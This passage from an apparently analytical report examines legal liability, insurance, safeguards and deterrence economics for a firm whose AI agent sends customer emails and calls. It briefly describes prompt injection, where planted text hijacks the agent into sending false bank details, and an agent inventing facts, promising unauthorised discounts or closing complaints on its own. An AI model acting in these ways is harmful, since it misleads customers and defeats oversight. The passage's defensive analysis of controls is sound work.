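The FTC's reversal in the Rytr case makes the agency less likely to pursue a vendor for what a customer's agent writes. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could generate product reviews, among other things. In 2024 the FTC alleged that a user could type a few words and receive a detailed review containing facts the user hadn't supplied. It accused Rytr of giving its subscribers the means to deceive consumers, and its order barred Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews.

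Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, dissented. He objected to treating a tool as illegal merely because somebody might use it for fraud. After he became chairman, the FTC adopted much the same view and set the order aside in December 2025. It concluded that the complaint did not allege enough to show a violation and that the order unjustifiably burdened AI development.

This reasoning protects a vendor whose general-purpose agent could write a false stock warning. It gives less protection to a vendor that designs or advertises its product for deception, or that knows a particular customer is using it that way. It does not protect Northgate, which sent the message. The principle behind the decision is sensible, since a maker of word processors is not liable for every fraudulent letter written with them, but the comparison is weaker when the product itself makes up the false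 fact.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product, and makes the manufacturer strictly liable if a defect causes certain kinds of harm. The manufacturer cannot exclude this liability to the injured person by contract.

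The Directive compensates individuals for:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

Purely financial loss is not on this list. Neither the builder who lost $85,000 over the invented fire certificate nor the customer who paid an attacker $90,000 could use the Directive. Most harm from business messages is purely financial, so the Directive will rarely apply.

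It could matter if a message led to an injury. Suppose Northgate's agent tells a German homeowner that she can use a solvent-based adhesive in a closed room, and the fumes put her in hospital. She might claim against the vendor as the manufacturer of defective software, or against Northgate if it had built the agent itself.

The manufacturer would argue that the homeowner was harmed by information, which the Directive's introductory text says is not a product. It could cite *Krone* (2021), in which a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The homeowner could answer that a newspaper only carries a writer's mistake, whereas this software produced the mistake itself. That seems the better argument, but no court appears to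 have decided the point.

### What a disclaimer can do

Northgate might try to leave some of the risk with recipients by adding a line to every email: "AI wrote this message. Prices and product claims are not binding until a manager confirms them."

This would help most in contract disputes. It could defeat a claim of apparent authority even for a 15% discount, as long as Northgate does not regularly ship orders without confirmation.

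A warning can also make it less reasonable to rely on a false statement. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. A Georgia court rejected Walters's defamation claim, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had quickly established that this answer was false. Northgate's builder had more reason to rely on the answer it received than a journalist experimenting with a chatbot, because it had asked a supplier about the supplier's own product and been given a certificate number. A general warning in the footer would do little to counter such a specific answer.

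Other duties do not depend on what the recipient believed about the sender's reliability. A disclaimer cannot supply the consent needed for an AI voice call, replace an opt-out link or make a misleading subject line accurate. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, small print generally does not cure a prominent false claim in the same message. It also does not protect a manager who knows the claim is false.

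Northgate may have to warn some people in any case. Anthropic requires its customers to tell their own users that factual statements in AI output may be false and need checking. This requirement probably covers people using a chat window on Northgate's website, but less clearly covers someone who only receives an email. The warning could also weaken Northgate's defence in a negligence case because it shows that Northgate expected errors. Northgate would need to show that it had done more about those errors than warn people.

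### Which insurance might respond

An insurance policy pays only for the kinds of loss it describes, so one bad message can fall between several policies.

| Policy | A Northgate claim it might cover | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability | The agent falsely says that a competitor's insulation failed a fire test | An exclusion for generative AI |
| Errors and omissions | The invented fire certificate | The policy may cover only professional services, not sales of goods |
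| Cyber | The hijacked emails and the leaked customer list | The policy may require a breach of security |
| Crime | Money stolen by deceiving the business | The customer sent the $90,000, not Northgate |

None of these policies would normally pay for the 60% discount, because insurers usually treat a bad bargain as a business risk, like any other pricing mistake.

The $1 million in damages for unlawful calls is also hard to insure against. The standard general liability form that many American insurers use excludes claims arising from violations of the TCPA, CAN-SPAM and other laws that restrict sending material or information. That wording would also exclude most claims under California's and Washington's email statutes.

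Policies without a clear exclusion may still cover these claims. In *Yahoo v. National Union* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that a policy covering publications that violate a person's right of privacy could cover unwanted text messages, if the insured business reasonably expected it to. But California law does not let insurers cover losses from a policyholder's wilful acts, so Northgate's insurance is unlikely to cover damages tripled for wilfulness.

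In January 2026, new generative AI exclusions for general liability policies became available to American insurers. Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts standard policy wording, wrote them. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation and disparaging a competitor's goods.

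These exclusions are optional, so Northgate must check whether its insurer has added one at renewal. The phrase "arising out of" is broad, so an exclusion that uses it would probably apply to an email that an AI agent drafted and an employee approved. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an even wider exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, including content or communications created with it.

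Cyber insurance looks more likely to cover a hijack. Some policies include "invoice manipulation" cover, which pays out when a criminal breaks into the policyholder's systems and sends its customers false payment instructions, and the policyholder goes unpaid as a result. That closely matches Northgate's $90,000 loss. But such cover usually requires a security failure or unauthorised access, and planted text may not count as either, much as it may fall outside the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Northgate should ask for wording that expressly covers prompt injection.

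### Insurance written for AI errors

Some insurers now sell cover for mistakes by AI systems. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, worked with underwriters at Lloyd's of London to launch a liability policy that covers claims arising when an AI system performs badly.

Armilla's cover depends on an assessment of the system and pays if performance later falls below the expected level. It may therefore not cover errors that the business already knew its agent would make. Suppose that Northgate's agent answered 95% of refund questions correctly when Armilla assessed it. The policy might pay if accuracy dropped to 85% after an update and customers sued, but it might not if accuracy stayed at 95% and one of the expected errors led to a claim.

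The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, takes a related approach by linking insurance to certification under its own standard for AI agents. Such conditions make test results and records valuable to a deployer even where it would be strictly liable.

Northgate must also describe its practices accurately when it applies for cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had misstated how widely it used multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password. The customer agreed to give up the policy. If Northgate told an insurer that employees reviewed its AI agent's messages when nobody did, it could lose its cover when it needed to claim.

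## Choosing safeguards that reduce liability, and responding after a bad message

The procedures an insurer asks about can also reduce what Northgate owes. Some laws excuse a business that took enough care to prevent a violation, and others only reduce its damages, but the rule on artificial-voice calls does neither.

### Due-care defences compared

| Law | What the business must prove | What it gains |
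|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM, in suits by states and internet providers | Commercially reasonable procedures, or a violation despite reasonable efforts to follow them | The court may reduce the damages |
| California's section 17529.5 | Procedures reasonably designed to prevent unlawful emails, set up and followed with due care | The court must reduce fixed damages to at most $100 an email and $100,000 an incident |
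| TCPA do-not-call rules | The call was an error, and the business routinely follows five practices | No liability |
| Canada's anti-spam law | It took all reasonable steps to prevent the violation | No liability |
| Britain's offence of failure to prevent fraud | Reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or good reason to have none | Acquittal |
| TCPA voice rule | **Care is no defence** | Nothing, although care makes triple damages less likely |

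CAN-SPAM gives businesses the least credit for safeguards. According to the text on govinfo, a court "may consider" a business's procedures when it sets damages, but the Act doesn't specify how much to reduce them. Care matters more when another firm sends the emails. Northgate can break a separate provision by letting others promote its goods in emails with false headers, but only if it should have known about the emails, expected to profit from them and "took no reasonable action" to prevent them or to detect and report them.

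California's reduction is more valuable because the court has no discretion over it. The state's Court of Appeal has held that the fixed damages are mandatory, according to Snell & Wilmer's *California's Anti-Spam Statute Has Vast Potential Consequences for Businesses*, so a judge probably cannot waive them just because a business was careful. Even with the reduction, claimants can recover their actual losses, and those who win can ask for their legal fees, under the text that Shouse Law reproduces.

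The do-not-call defence is the most specific. The FCC's regulation, in the eCFR's *§ 64.1200 Delivery restrictions*, requires a business to have:

- written procedures for following the do-not-call rules;
- training for its staff and for any firm that helps it comply;
- its own list of numbers that it may not call;
- a process for checking numbers against a copy of the national registry no more than 31 days old, with records of the checks;
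- a process to ensure that it pays for its own access to the registry and uses the data only for compliance.

The training requirement presumably applies to the employees who write the AI agent's prompts and prepare its calling lists, since the agent itself is not staff. A vendor that screens those lists for Northgate would need training too.

MS Law Group's *Unlocking the TCPA's Do Not Call Safe Harbor* points out that none of this helps with the voice rule. Orrick (2022) describes a company that made prerecorded calls to a number whose previous user had consented. The company did not know that the number had been reassigned, but the court found "no basis" in the statute for a defence of good faith or reasonable reliance. The FCC has since set up a database of reassigned numbers, and its rules include a narrow exception that protects a caller who checks the database and gets a wrong answer.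 If Northgate's agent makes 2,000 AI voice calls without consent, excellent procedures may save the company from triple damages, but it still owes the basic $1 million.

The British defence matters only if a person has committed fraud, such as a sales manager who told the agent to invent certificates. Government guidance recommends measures including a risk assessment, training, checks on business partners and regular monitoring. The offence is new, so courts have had little opportunity to decide what is reasonable.

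### The 3,000 Californian emails with due care

Suppose again that 3,000 Californian strangers receive a misleading subject line. This time one marketing employee is responsible, having told the agent to write "Re: your order" in breach of Northgate's written rules. The court accepts that Northgate had set up and followed reasonable procedures:

3,000 × $100 = $300,000.

The lower cap of $100,000 per incident then applies.

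| How Northgate sent the 3,000 emails | Maximum without due care | Maximum with due care |
|---|---|---|
| One near-identical email in a single mailing | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Near-identical emails in three mailings of 1,000 | $3 million | $300,000 |
| A substantially different email to each person | $3 million | $300,000 |

If 2,000 of the recipients were lapsed customers, who cannot claim, the maximum with due care would be $100,000 however Northgate sent the emails.

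The defence is poorly suited to subject lines, because a subject line breaks the section only if somebody knew it would mislead. If that person ran Northgate's compliance procedures, the firm would struggle to show that it had followed them with due care. The reduction probably helps most with false headers and borrowed domain names, where claimants may not have to prove knowledge.

### What courts and regulators have accepted

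California's statute does not list adequate practices, so Northgate would probably offer the kind of evidence that has worked under the do-not-call rules. In *Van Elzen v. American Home Shield Corporation* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin accepted such evidence from a home-warranty company that had texted David Van Elzen four times although his number was on the do-not-call registry. The company produced an online form with his name, his phone number and a consent notice above the button. Van Elzen denied submitting the form, pointing out that the email address misspelled his name and that, as a renter, he had no reason to want a home warranty.

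Judge William Griesbach thought the company's evidence of consent was strong but held that only a jury could decide whether Van Elzen was telling the truth. The company still won because of its procedures, which included a written policy, a training manual, software that blocked numbers on its own do-not-call list, and contracts that required outside firms to follow the rules. Van Elzen objected that the company had not shown that it used the national do-not-call registry to stop calls. Griesbach found it enough that the company had bought access to the registry and never made cold calls. Northgate could not make that argument if its agent calls strangers.

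Van Elzen's claim would now fail in Wisconsin for a different reason under *Steidinger*, because he sued over texts, not calls. Griesbach's reasoning about the defence is still useful for calls. Charter Communications succeeded with the same defence in 2016 after phoning a man on the registry four times. JD Supra's *Charter Defeats TCPA Class Action* explains that Charter had reasonably mistaken him for an existing customer.

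In a government lawsuit over millions of sales calls, however, a federal judge held that Dish Network was not entitled to the defence, according to a 2015 opinion on the FTC's website. Dish's contract terms and warnings to its dealer also failed to protect it in *Krakauer*. In a passage quoted in Manatt's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $61M Award Against Dish*, the appeal court added that a company's repeated claims of ignorance about a widespread problem can be a sign that violations are "known, tolerated and even encouraged".

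The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), which enforces Canada's anti-spam law, gives the fullest explanation of a failed defence. CRTC (2017) found that CompuFinder, a training company, had sent 317 emails without consent, 87 of which had a broken unsubscribe link alongside a working one. In its defence, CompuFinder said it had hired six people to ask clients for consent, sought the regulator's advice, processed nearly every unsubscribe request and brought in compliance consultants.

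The consultants arrived eight months after the last violation, so they could not have prevented it. CompuFinder had learned of the broken link from complaints rather than its own tests, and nobody knew how many people had tried the link and given up. The company also described no written policies, audits or monitoring from the period of the violations. The regulator cut the proposed penalty from C$1.1 million to C$200,000 but rejected the defence.

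The CRTC's *Guidelines to help businesses develop corporate compliance programs* (2014) had recommended those measures shortly before the law took effect. They suggest, for instance, that a business monitor a statistically significant share of its campaigns. They set lower expectations for small firms, and warn that even a good programme may not be a complete defence.

Negligence law has no such checklist, but expectations are probably rising. Monroy argues in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable, and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate.

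### Matching controls to the law

The model may break a rule in its prompt. A stronger control is to put ordinary software between the agent and the email service to block any message that breaks a rule.

| Control | Where it helps legally | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression list | Opt-outs and the do-not-call defence | Keeping one list across every tool | The agent does not recognise a refusal |
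| Consent records | AI voice calls and Canadian email | Storing evidence for each person | The record does not prove who consented |
| Human approval | False claims, prices and bank details | Staff time and slower replies | Employees approve without reading |
| Discount and spending limits in code | Contract and negligence claims | Less freedom to bargain | The agent makes the promise in ordinary prose |
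| Volume limits | Any law with damages per message | Slower campaigns | Nobody checks the first batch |
| Separating untrusted text from the power to send | Hijacked messages | A less flexible agent | The attack passes through in a summary |
| Testing | Most due-care defences | Staff time after every update | Real customers write differently |
| Logs | Proof of every defence | Storage and privacy duties | They can also help the claimant |

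A suppression list holds the addresses and numbers that Northgate must not contact. The software should check the list immediately before sending each message, and should not dial if its copy of the registry is more than 31 days old. The FCC's regulation requires a business to honour a do-not-call request for five years, but the list works only if the agent passes the request on to it. When a reply is ambiguous, the safest setting is to stop marketing to that person until an employee has read the reply.

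An AI agent could repeat the failures in CompuFinder's consent records thousands of times. The company relied on an address that a third party had copied into a directory, and on a university page that listed the recipient as a retired professor. It also submitted screenshots that proved only that certain addresses were in its database. Northgate should keep the page, form or recording showing consent itself, with the date and the exact wording.

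Written consent is still the safest for an AI call, but Griesbach held in *Van Elzen* that the TCPA does not require it, citing a 2026 Fifth Circuit decision, *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control*, that reached the same conclusion. Even a perfect copy of a web form does not prove who filled it in. Northgate could reduce the risk that someone entered another person's number by having the form require a code sent to that number.

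Approval works best if Northgate limits it to risky messages. If 2% of its 20,000 emails (400) mention bank details or a discount above 10%, and an employee spends two minutes on each, approving them would take about 13 hours, compared with 167 hours to skim all 20,000.

After a few hundred harmless messages, however, the employee may start clicking "approve" without reading. That can leave Northgate worse off than having no approval step. If the employee has the power to agree prices, the click may give the agent actual authority to offer a discount it otherwise couldn't, and the log may record that a named person approved a false safety claim after three seconds. Northgate can measure the problem by adding deliberately wrong messages to the queue and blocking them after the employee's review. If the employee catches only 12 out of 20, about 40% of real errors may be getting through.

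The software can enforce the discount limit by making the agent enter its proposed discount in a separate field, rejecting anything above 10%, and inserting the price into the email. It can also hold back any email that contains another percentage or sum of money, but it might still miss a discount written in words, such as "I'll knock a quarter off". Spending limits don't block written promises either. A limit on Sebastian Heyneman's payment card would not have stopped his agent from promising 24,000 francs to the organiser in Davos.

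Volume limits are especially useful where care is no defence. If Northgate allows its agent 100 calls a day, the 2,000 calls take 20 working days. But if an employee checks the first day's calls and discovers that nobody consented, the basic damages are:

100 × $500 = $50,000.

Sending emails in batches could increase liability in California, where each mailing may count as a separate incident. Even with due care, sending 3,000 near-identical emails in 30 batches could raise the maximum liability from $100,000 to $300,000. Northgate could instead send a test batch of 100 and then the other 2,900 together, for a maximum of $110,000.

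An agent can be split into two components to separate untrusted text from the power to send messages. The first reads incoming emails but has no tools, and may pass on only a few fixed items, such as a customer number and a type of question. The second can write to customers but never sees the original email, so an attacker's instruction has no direct route to it. The split makes the agent worse at unusual enquiries, and staff will be tempted to add a free-text summary, which could carry an attacker's instruction. Northgate should therefore also block every bank account number except its own.

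A test that is too small can give false confidence. Suppose Northgate reads 300 test messages, which takes five hours at a minute each, and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean about 200 bad emails in a campaign of 20,000. Northgate also needs to repeat the test when the vendor updates the model, because earlier results may no longer apply.

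### Logs as evidence

A useful log records who set each goal, which instructions and permissions were in force, what the agent read, what it tried to send and who approved it. Berlinger and Correa advise businesses to also keep records of training, audits and technical safeguards so that they can show due care. The business has to prove most of these defences, so a careful firm without records may lose to a claimant who denies having consented.

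Clear records can also end a case early. Faegre Drinker's *TCPA Case Tossed Because Defendant’s Unequivocal Records Trumped Plaintiff’s Equivocal Recollection* (2026) describes a lawsuit against Monterey Financial Services, a debt collector accused of continuing to call someone who had told it to stop. A Texas federal court ruled for the company without a trial because it had clear records and the claimant's memory was uncertain.

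But the same records can prove the claimant's case. In *Krakauer*, the court let more than 18,000 people sue together partly because the defendant's own records could settle issues such as whether it had a business relationship with each of them, according to TCPAWorld's *TCPA's DNC Provisions Deemed Model of Clarity* (2019). An AI agent's log can reveal much more than a list of calls. It may contain the prompt in which a manager asked for subject lines that look like replies, or show that the agent closed three complaints about an invented certificate on its own.

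Regulators ask for records too. From October 2025 to March 2026, Canada's anti-spam enforcers issued 96 notices to produce, which demand information, and two demands to preserve data, but only 11 warning or information letters (CRTC, 2026).

Northgate should decide how long to keep its logs before any dispute begins. People generally have four years to sue under the TCPA, so Northgate may need its record of a call years later. But old logs are a privacy risk, because they contain customers' messages and a hijacked agent might be able to read them. Once a lawsuit is likely, Northgate has to stop routine deletion. If a business destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the business.

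### After a bad message

Suppose a customer phones on Monday morning to ask whether an email offering 25% off is genuine. An employee finds that the agent has sent the offer to 400 customers and that 12 have already ordered. Northgate should take these steps in order, though several may have to happen within the same hour:

1. **Stop sending.** An employee revokes the agent's access to the email service and cancels any scheduled messages. Telling the agent to stop is less reliable. The CMA's research also recommends "effective override mechanisms", according to Lewis Silkin.
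2. **Preserve the logs.** Northgate turns off automatic deletion and copies the prompts, permissions and model version before anyone corrects them. It asks the vendor to do the same, because the vendor may delete its own copies within weeks.
3. **Identify the recipients.** An employee searches every sent message for the same mistake, including differently worded versions, and does not rely on the agent's own summary.
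4. **Correct or withdraw.** A person writes to all 400 customers with a subject line that makes the correction obvious. The email should contain no advertising, so that it does not become another marketing message. Northgate can withdraw the discount from customers who have not accepted it. If the mistake was an unlawful AI call to a mobile, apologising in the same AI voice could be a second violation.
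5. **Avoid ratifying the mistake.** Northgate holds the 12 orders before its software ships them. If it decides to honour some of them, it should say that this is a one-off concession and that the agent cannot approve discounts above 10%.
6. **Notify anyone the law requires.** A pricing mistake may require no official notice, but a leak of European contacts' data can start the 72-hour deadline. If a customer has paid an attacker, the banks should hear immediately, while they may still be able to recover the money.
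7. **Tell the insurer and the vendor.** Many policies require prompt notice and do not let the business admit liability or settle without the insurer's consent. Northgate should therefore contact its insurer before it offers anyone compensation. Its notice to the vendor should describe the fault and ask for a repair.

Northgate should then fix the cause, even if it worries that a new safeguard will look like an admission. Under the federal rules of evidence, a claimant generally cannot use a later improvement to prove that the business was negligent before. The improvement will not excuse the 400 emails, just as CompuFinder's later use of consultants could not excuse its earlier emails, but it can support a due-care defence if something goes wrong again.

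## Testing whether the law makes adequate safeguards worth their cost

Northgate pays for its safeguards every year, even though the lawsuit they are meant to prevent may never come. If the firm looks only at the money, it will buy a safeguard that costs less than the liability the firm expects to avoid. Economists therefore judge a liability rule partly by whether it makes firms buy the safeguards worth having.

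### The incentive calculation

A firm's expected saving from a safeguard depends on three numbers:

saving = fall in the chance of harm × sum owed × chance of having to pay.

Suppose Northgate's AI agent has a 10% chance of causing customers $1 million of harm this year, and a $60,000 control would cut that chance to 2%. The control would prevent $80,000 of harm on average, so it is worth its price to society. Northgate will find it worth buying only if it expects to pay for the harm. It may not have to, because customers may never notice the harm, may not sue, or may be unable to prove their case.

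| Sum owed | Chance of having to pay | Expected saving | Does the firm buy the $60,000 control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100% | $80,000 | Yes |
| $1 million | 50% | $40,000 | No |
| $3 million | 50% | $120,000 | Yes |
| $3 million | 20% | $48,000 | No |
| $1 million, but the firm has only $400,000 to lose | 100% | $32,000 | No |

Larger damages can make up for a low chance of paying. The usual rule in economics is to set damages at the harm divided by that chance. If Northgate pays in only one case out of five, damages of $5 million for $1 million of harm would restore the $80,000 saving. Triple damages are enough only if the firm pays at least a third of the time. Raising damages would not affect the firm in the last row, because it cannot lose more than it has. The control would pay for itself only if that firm had at least $750,000 to lose.

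The calculation leaves out some of Northgate's other reasons to be careful, such as keeping its customers. It also assumes that the firm knows the probabilities. Kolt quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who point out that "to efficiently deter behavior, we must be able to predict it". Northgate may have only a rough idea of how often its agent makes serious mistakes, and a vendor's update could suddenly change the rate.

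### Strict liability, negligence and the number of messages

Under strict liability, Northgate still pays for the 2% of cases that the control does not prevent. Under negligence, a court may decide that a firm with the control took reasonable care and owes nothing. The control then saves Northgate its whole expected liability of $100,000, rather than $80,000. It is worth buying if the chance of having to pay without it is at least 60%, compared with 75% under strict liability. A complete due-care defence has the same effect.

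However, negligence is harder to prove, so a business is usually less likely to have to pay. If customers would win 80% of the time under strict liability but 50% under negligence, the control saves $64,000 under the first rule and $50,000 under the second, so Northgate would buy it only under strict liability.

The two rules also differ in how they affect the number of messages. *LIABILITY FOR AI AGENTS* (2025), by Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, explains the standard theory. Once a firm has taken the required care, victims bear the remaining harm under negligence, so the firm has no reason to limit how much of the activity it does. Suppose Northgate already has the control and is considering one more campaign, which would earn $15,000 and carry a 2% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $20,000, more than the campaign would earn. Northgate would cancel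 it under strict liability but run it under negligence.

This difference matters more for AI agents than for sales staff. A salesperson's wages limit how many people a firm can afford to contact, while another thousand emails from an AI agent cost very little.

One drawback of strict liability is that it gives victims less reason to protect themselves. Herbosch would reduce compensation for people who could have avoided the harm, but sees little point in doing so when they did not know that an AI system was involved. He favours strict liability for the developers of complex systems. For deployers, he prefers a duty of care that rises with their knowledge of the system and comes close to strict liability in simple cases. Northgate's discount limit looks like a simple case, since the firm set the limit itself and can check any price against it.

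### Evidence on deterrence

Older laws on data breaches, spam and telemarketing have had mixed results. In 2011, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared American states before and after they required businesses to disclose data breaches, and found that the laws had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. The effect was modest, but these laws mainly require firms to tell people about a breach, which makes the consequences harder to avoid.

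Alex Kigerl studied a large archive of junk email and concluded in 2009 that CAN-SPAM had no observable effect on the amount of spam. Telemarketing law did better at first. In a Harris poll a few months after the national do-not-call registry opened in 2003, 92% of those who had signed up said they were receiving fewer sales calls. Yet Americans received more than 50 billion robocalls in 2024, according to the call-blocking company YouMail, whose count includes lawful calls such as reminders.

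A likely explanation is that these laws influence businesses that regulators and claimants can find. A criminal who sends spam under a false name will almost never have to pay a penalty, so its size hardly matters. Northgate trades under its own name and has assets, so it is more like the telemarketers who obeyed the registry. But none of this research covered businesses that use AI agents.

Surveys suggest that many deployers are not very careful. In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed all its output before use. A similar share said that employees checked no more than a fifth of it. In another 2025 survey, for SailPoint, which sells products for securing AI agents, 80% of companies said their agents had taken unintended actions, but only 44% had policies for securing them. Neither survey can show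 whether different liability rules would have changed the answers. Leaving some output unchecked may also be sensible because, as Herbosch notes, checking everything by hand would prevent most harm but remove much of the benefit of using the system.

### Whether existing law is enough

The best argument for leaving the law mostly alone is that deployers already cannot defend themselves by blaming the AI. AB 316 bars that defence in California, and courts elsewhere have shown little sympathy for it. Herbosch thinks that legal scholars often exaggerate how unpredictable AI is, and that courts already handle uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure that the right treatment would have saved the patient. He concludes that tort law needs targeted changes rather than an overhaul.

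Another argument for gradual change is that nobody can design a complete legal framework in advance, because nobody can anticipate every dispute. *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a 2024 Hyperdimensional blog post, makes this argument and proposes letting courts adapt agency law one case at a time. Legislatures can also update particular statutes. Pennsylvania amended its telemarketing law to address AI-generated messaging from 19 October 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

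Businesses that make sales calls face a real risk of being sued. PossibleNOW's *TCPA LITIGATION TRENDS* (2026) counted 2,628 suits under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 2025, up 60% from 1,641 the year before. Filings have been uneven in 2026. TCPAWorld's *APRIL TCPA FILINGS OFF THE CHART* (2026) reported 255 class actions in April, a monthly record. Its *WOAH TCPA CLASS ACTIONS DOWN MASSIVELY IN JULY* (2026) reported only 108 in July, 45% fewer than in July 2025, although the total for the first seven months was still 9.7% higher than a year earlier.

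Claimants also filed more than 12,200 federal class actions of all kinds in 2025, about 25% more than in 2024, according to LexisNexis' *Federal Class Action Statistics 2026* (2026). In a report described in Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*, the research firm Lex Machina sees no sign that consumer protection suits will slow down as AI tools give people more to complain about.

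These figures show that a business that makes unlawful calls runs a serious risk of being sued, but they do not prove that the law deters anyone. If every business obeyed the rules, there would be few good cases to bring, so a rise in lawsuits may mean that businesses are breaking the law more often. It may also mean that lawyers have become better at finding violations.

But the risk is uneven. According to PossibleNOW, 397 repeat plaintiffs filed 54% of the cases in 2025, and four lawyers handled more than a third. One of those lawyers filed no cases in 2023 and 530 in 2025. California had about a third of the cases, and seven states had none. Northgate's calculation could therefore depend more on where its customers live than on how badly its agent behaves.

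The case that existing law makes adequate safeguards worth their cost is convincing for AI voice calls, where damages are high, claimants do not have to prove carelessness, and experienced lawyers are looking for violations. It is weaker for false statements to customers, who may have no fixed sum to claim and no reason to suspect the statement was false.

### Harms that nobody sues over

In the earlier refund example, Northgate's agent wrongly rejected 200 requests worth $150 each. If only 10 of those customers persist until they get their money, Northgate pays them $1,500 and keeps the other $28,500. A weekly review costing $5,000 would have prevented the whole $30,000 loss, but Northgate has no financial reason to pay for it unless a regulator steps in or customers start to leave.

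A class action could solve this problem, but a court may refuse to allow one. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports that a federal judge in Maryland denied class certification in September 2026 in a case about prerecorded appointment reminders. If the 2,000 people Northgate called had to sue separately and only 20 did, the basic damages would fall from $1 million to $10,000.

Settlements also pay much less than the statutory sums. Levine (2026), in *Coast Dental Text Message Settlement*, reports that people who kept receiving reminders from a dental company after replying "STOP" can claim up to $59 in cash or a voucher of up to $99 towards an electric toothbrush. The Act's usual figure is $500 for each violation. Levine (2026), in *Davison Design $30K Washington Text Settlement*, describes a $30,000 fund for unwanted marketing texts, which eligible claimants will share equally.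 Each would get $500 if 60 people claimed, or $50 if 600 did.

Small payments to individuals do not by themselves prove that the law is too weak. Deterrence depends on the total a business pays, including its own lawyers' fees, and claimants may accept less because their case is doubtful. But a business that expects to settle a claim for $30,000 would not spend $60,000 on a control to prevent it unless its legal costs were also high.

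Claims are also hard to prove because most of the evidence is on the business's own systems. Firms with few assets are an even harder problem. A new company can send as many messages as Northgate and close when the first large claim arrives, leaving its customers without compensation.

This criticism is strongest for small financial losses and for firms that could not pay a large judgment. It is much weaker for a solvent business that faces fixed damages and a class action.

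### Fixed damages for trivial faults

For such a business, the law may instead be too harsh. An unwanted call might waste a minute or two of the recipient's time and irritate them. If that harm is valued at $5 per call, Northgate's 2,000 calls did $10,000 of harm, but the basic damages are $1 million, or 100 times as much.

One way to judge the size of damages is to compare them with the harm divided by the chance that the caller pays. By that measure, $500 for a $5 harm is about right if the caller pays for only one call in 100. An anonymous robocaller may pay for about that share of its calls, or even less. But Northgate keeps records of all its calls, and in a successful class action it could pay for nearly every one. So $500 is probably too high for Northgate and too low for callers who hide.

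Excessive damages can also make a firm spend too much on safeguards. In the earlier example, damages of $3 million that Northgate was certain to pay would make the control worth up to $240,000 to the firm, although it prevents only $80,000 of harm. Some firms may stop sending useful messages. The Maryland and Coast Dental cases both concerned appointment reminders, which many patients want.

Some of the money goes towards avoiding lawsuits rather than preventing violations. PossibleNOW, which sells compliance services, calls it "essential" for businesses to keep lists of frequent litigants so that they can avoid contacting them. Such a list lowers Northgate's chance of being sued, but it doesn't protect the other people who receive the same unlawful call. In the formula, it reduces the third number but not the first.

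Fixed damages can justifiably exceed a claimant's actual loss, because privacy is hard to price, few people would sue for $5, and repeat litigants may be doing enforcement work that regulators lack the staff to do. But these reasons do not justify charging a firm with good procedures the same high sum as one that ignores the rules. Washington's cut from $500 to $100 an email reduces the excess, but it applies equally to careful and careless senders.

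### Risks that vendors control

Deployers may also be the wrong people to hold responsible. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) sets out an argument for placing liability on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. The users of an AI agent may be unable to tell whether it has a dangerous defect, or to fix one they find.

Suppose a vendor has 100 customers like Northgate and could make the same improvement to all their agents for $200,000. If each customer bought its own $60,000 control, the total would be $6 million. The vendor's improvement would prevent $8 million of expected harm, so it is clearly the better option. But if the vendor's contracts cap its liability at $30,000 per customer, its own saving is at most:

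100 × 8% × $30,000 = $240,000.

If it had to pay only half the time, it would save $120,000 and skip the improvement.

In theory, the market could correct this. If each customer paid the vendor an extra $2,000, the payments would cover the whole cost and each customer would still be far better off. Under the Coase theorem, parties who can bargain easily will reach an efficient arrangement whoever is liable at the start. Herbosch doubts that the theorem fully applies here, because customers lack good information about the system's risks and even the developer cannot predict everything the system will do. Northgate, for example, has no easy way to know whether the improvement it would be paying for works.

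Gabison and Xian acknowledge that vendors may refuse to accept a risk they cannot measure, because they do not know how each customer will use the product. For example, a model supplier cannot tell whether a builder agreed to a call, and it did not choose Northgate's returns policy.

Vendors also have reasons other than liability to improve their products. OpenAI greatly improved its models' resistance to prompt injection, even though its terms leave most losses with its customers. Competition and reputation probably explain part of this, but they may give vendors less reason to fix defects that customers cannot see or do not test for.

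The argument therefore holds for only some messages. Vendors are usually better placed to reduce invented facts, and resistance to planted instructions has to start with the model. But Northgate is better placed to check consent, opt-outs, prices and bank details. The largest sums in its examples come from calls made without consent, which are mainly Northgate's responsibility.

Dividing the loss is difficult when the instructions and the model both contributed to it. Kolt calls this the "many hands problem" and cites research suggesting that companies may deliberately complicate their supply chains to make responsibility harder to trace. A court can start with Yao's test of where the agent departed from its permitted task, but it must still decide whether better instructions or a better model would have prevented the departure.

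### Compulsory insurance

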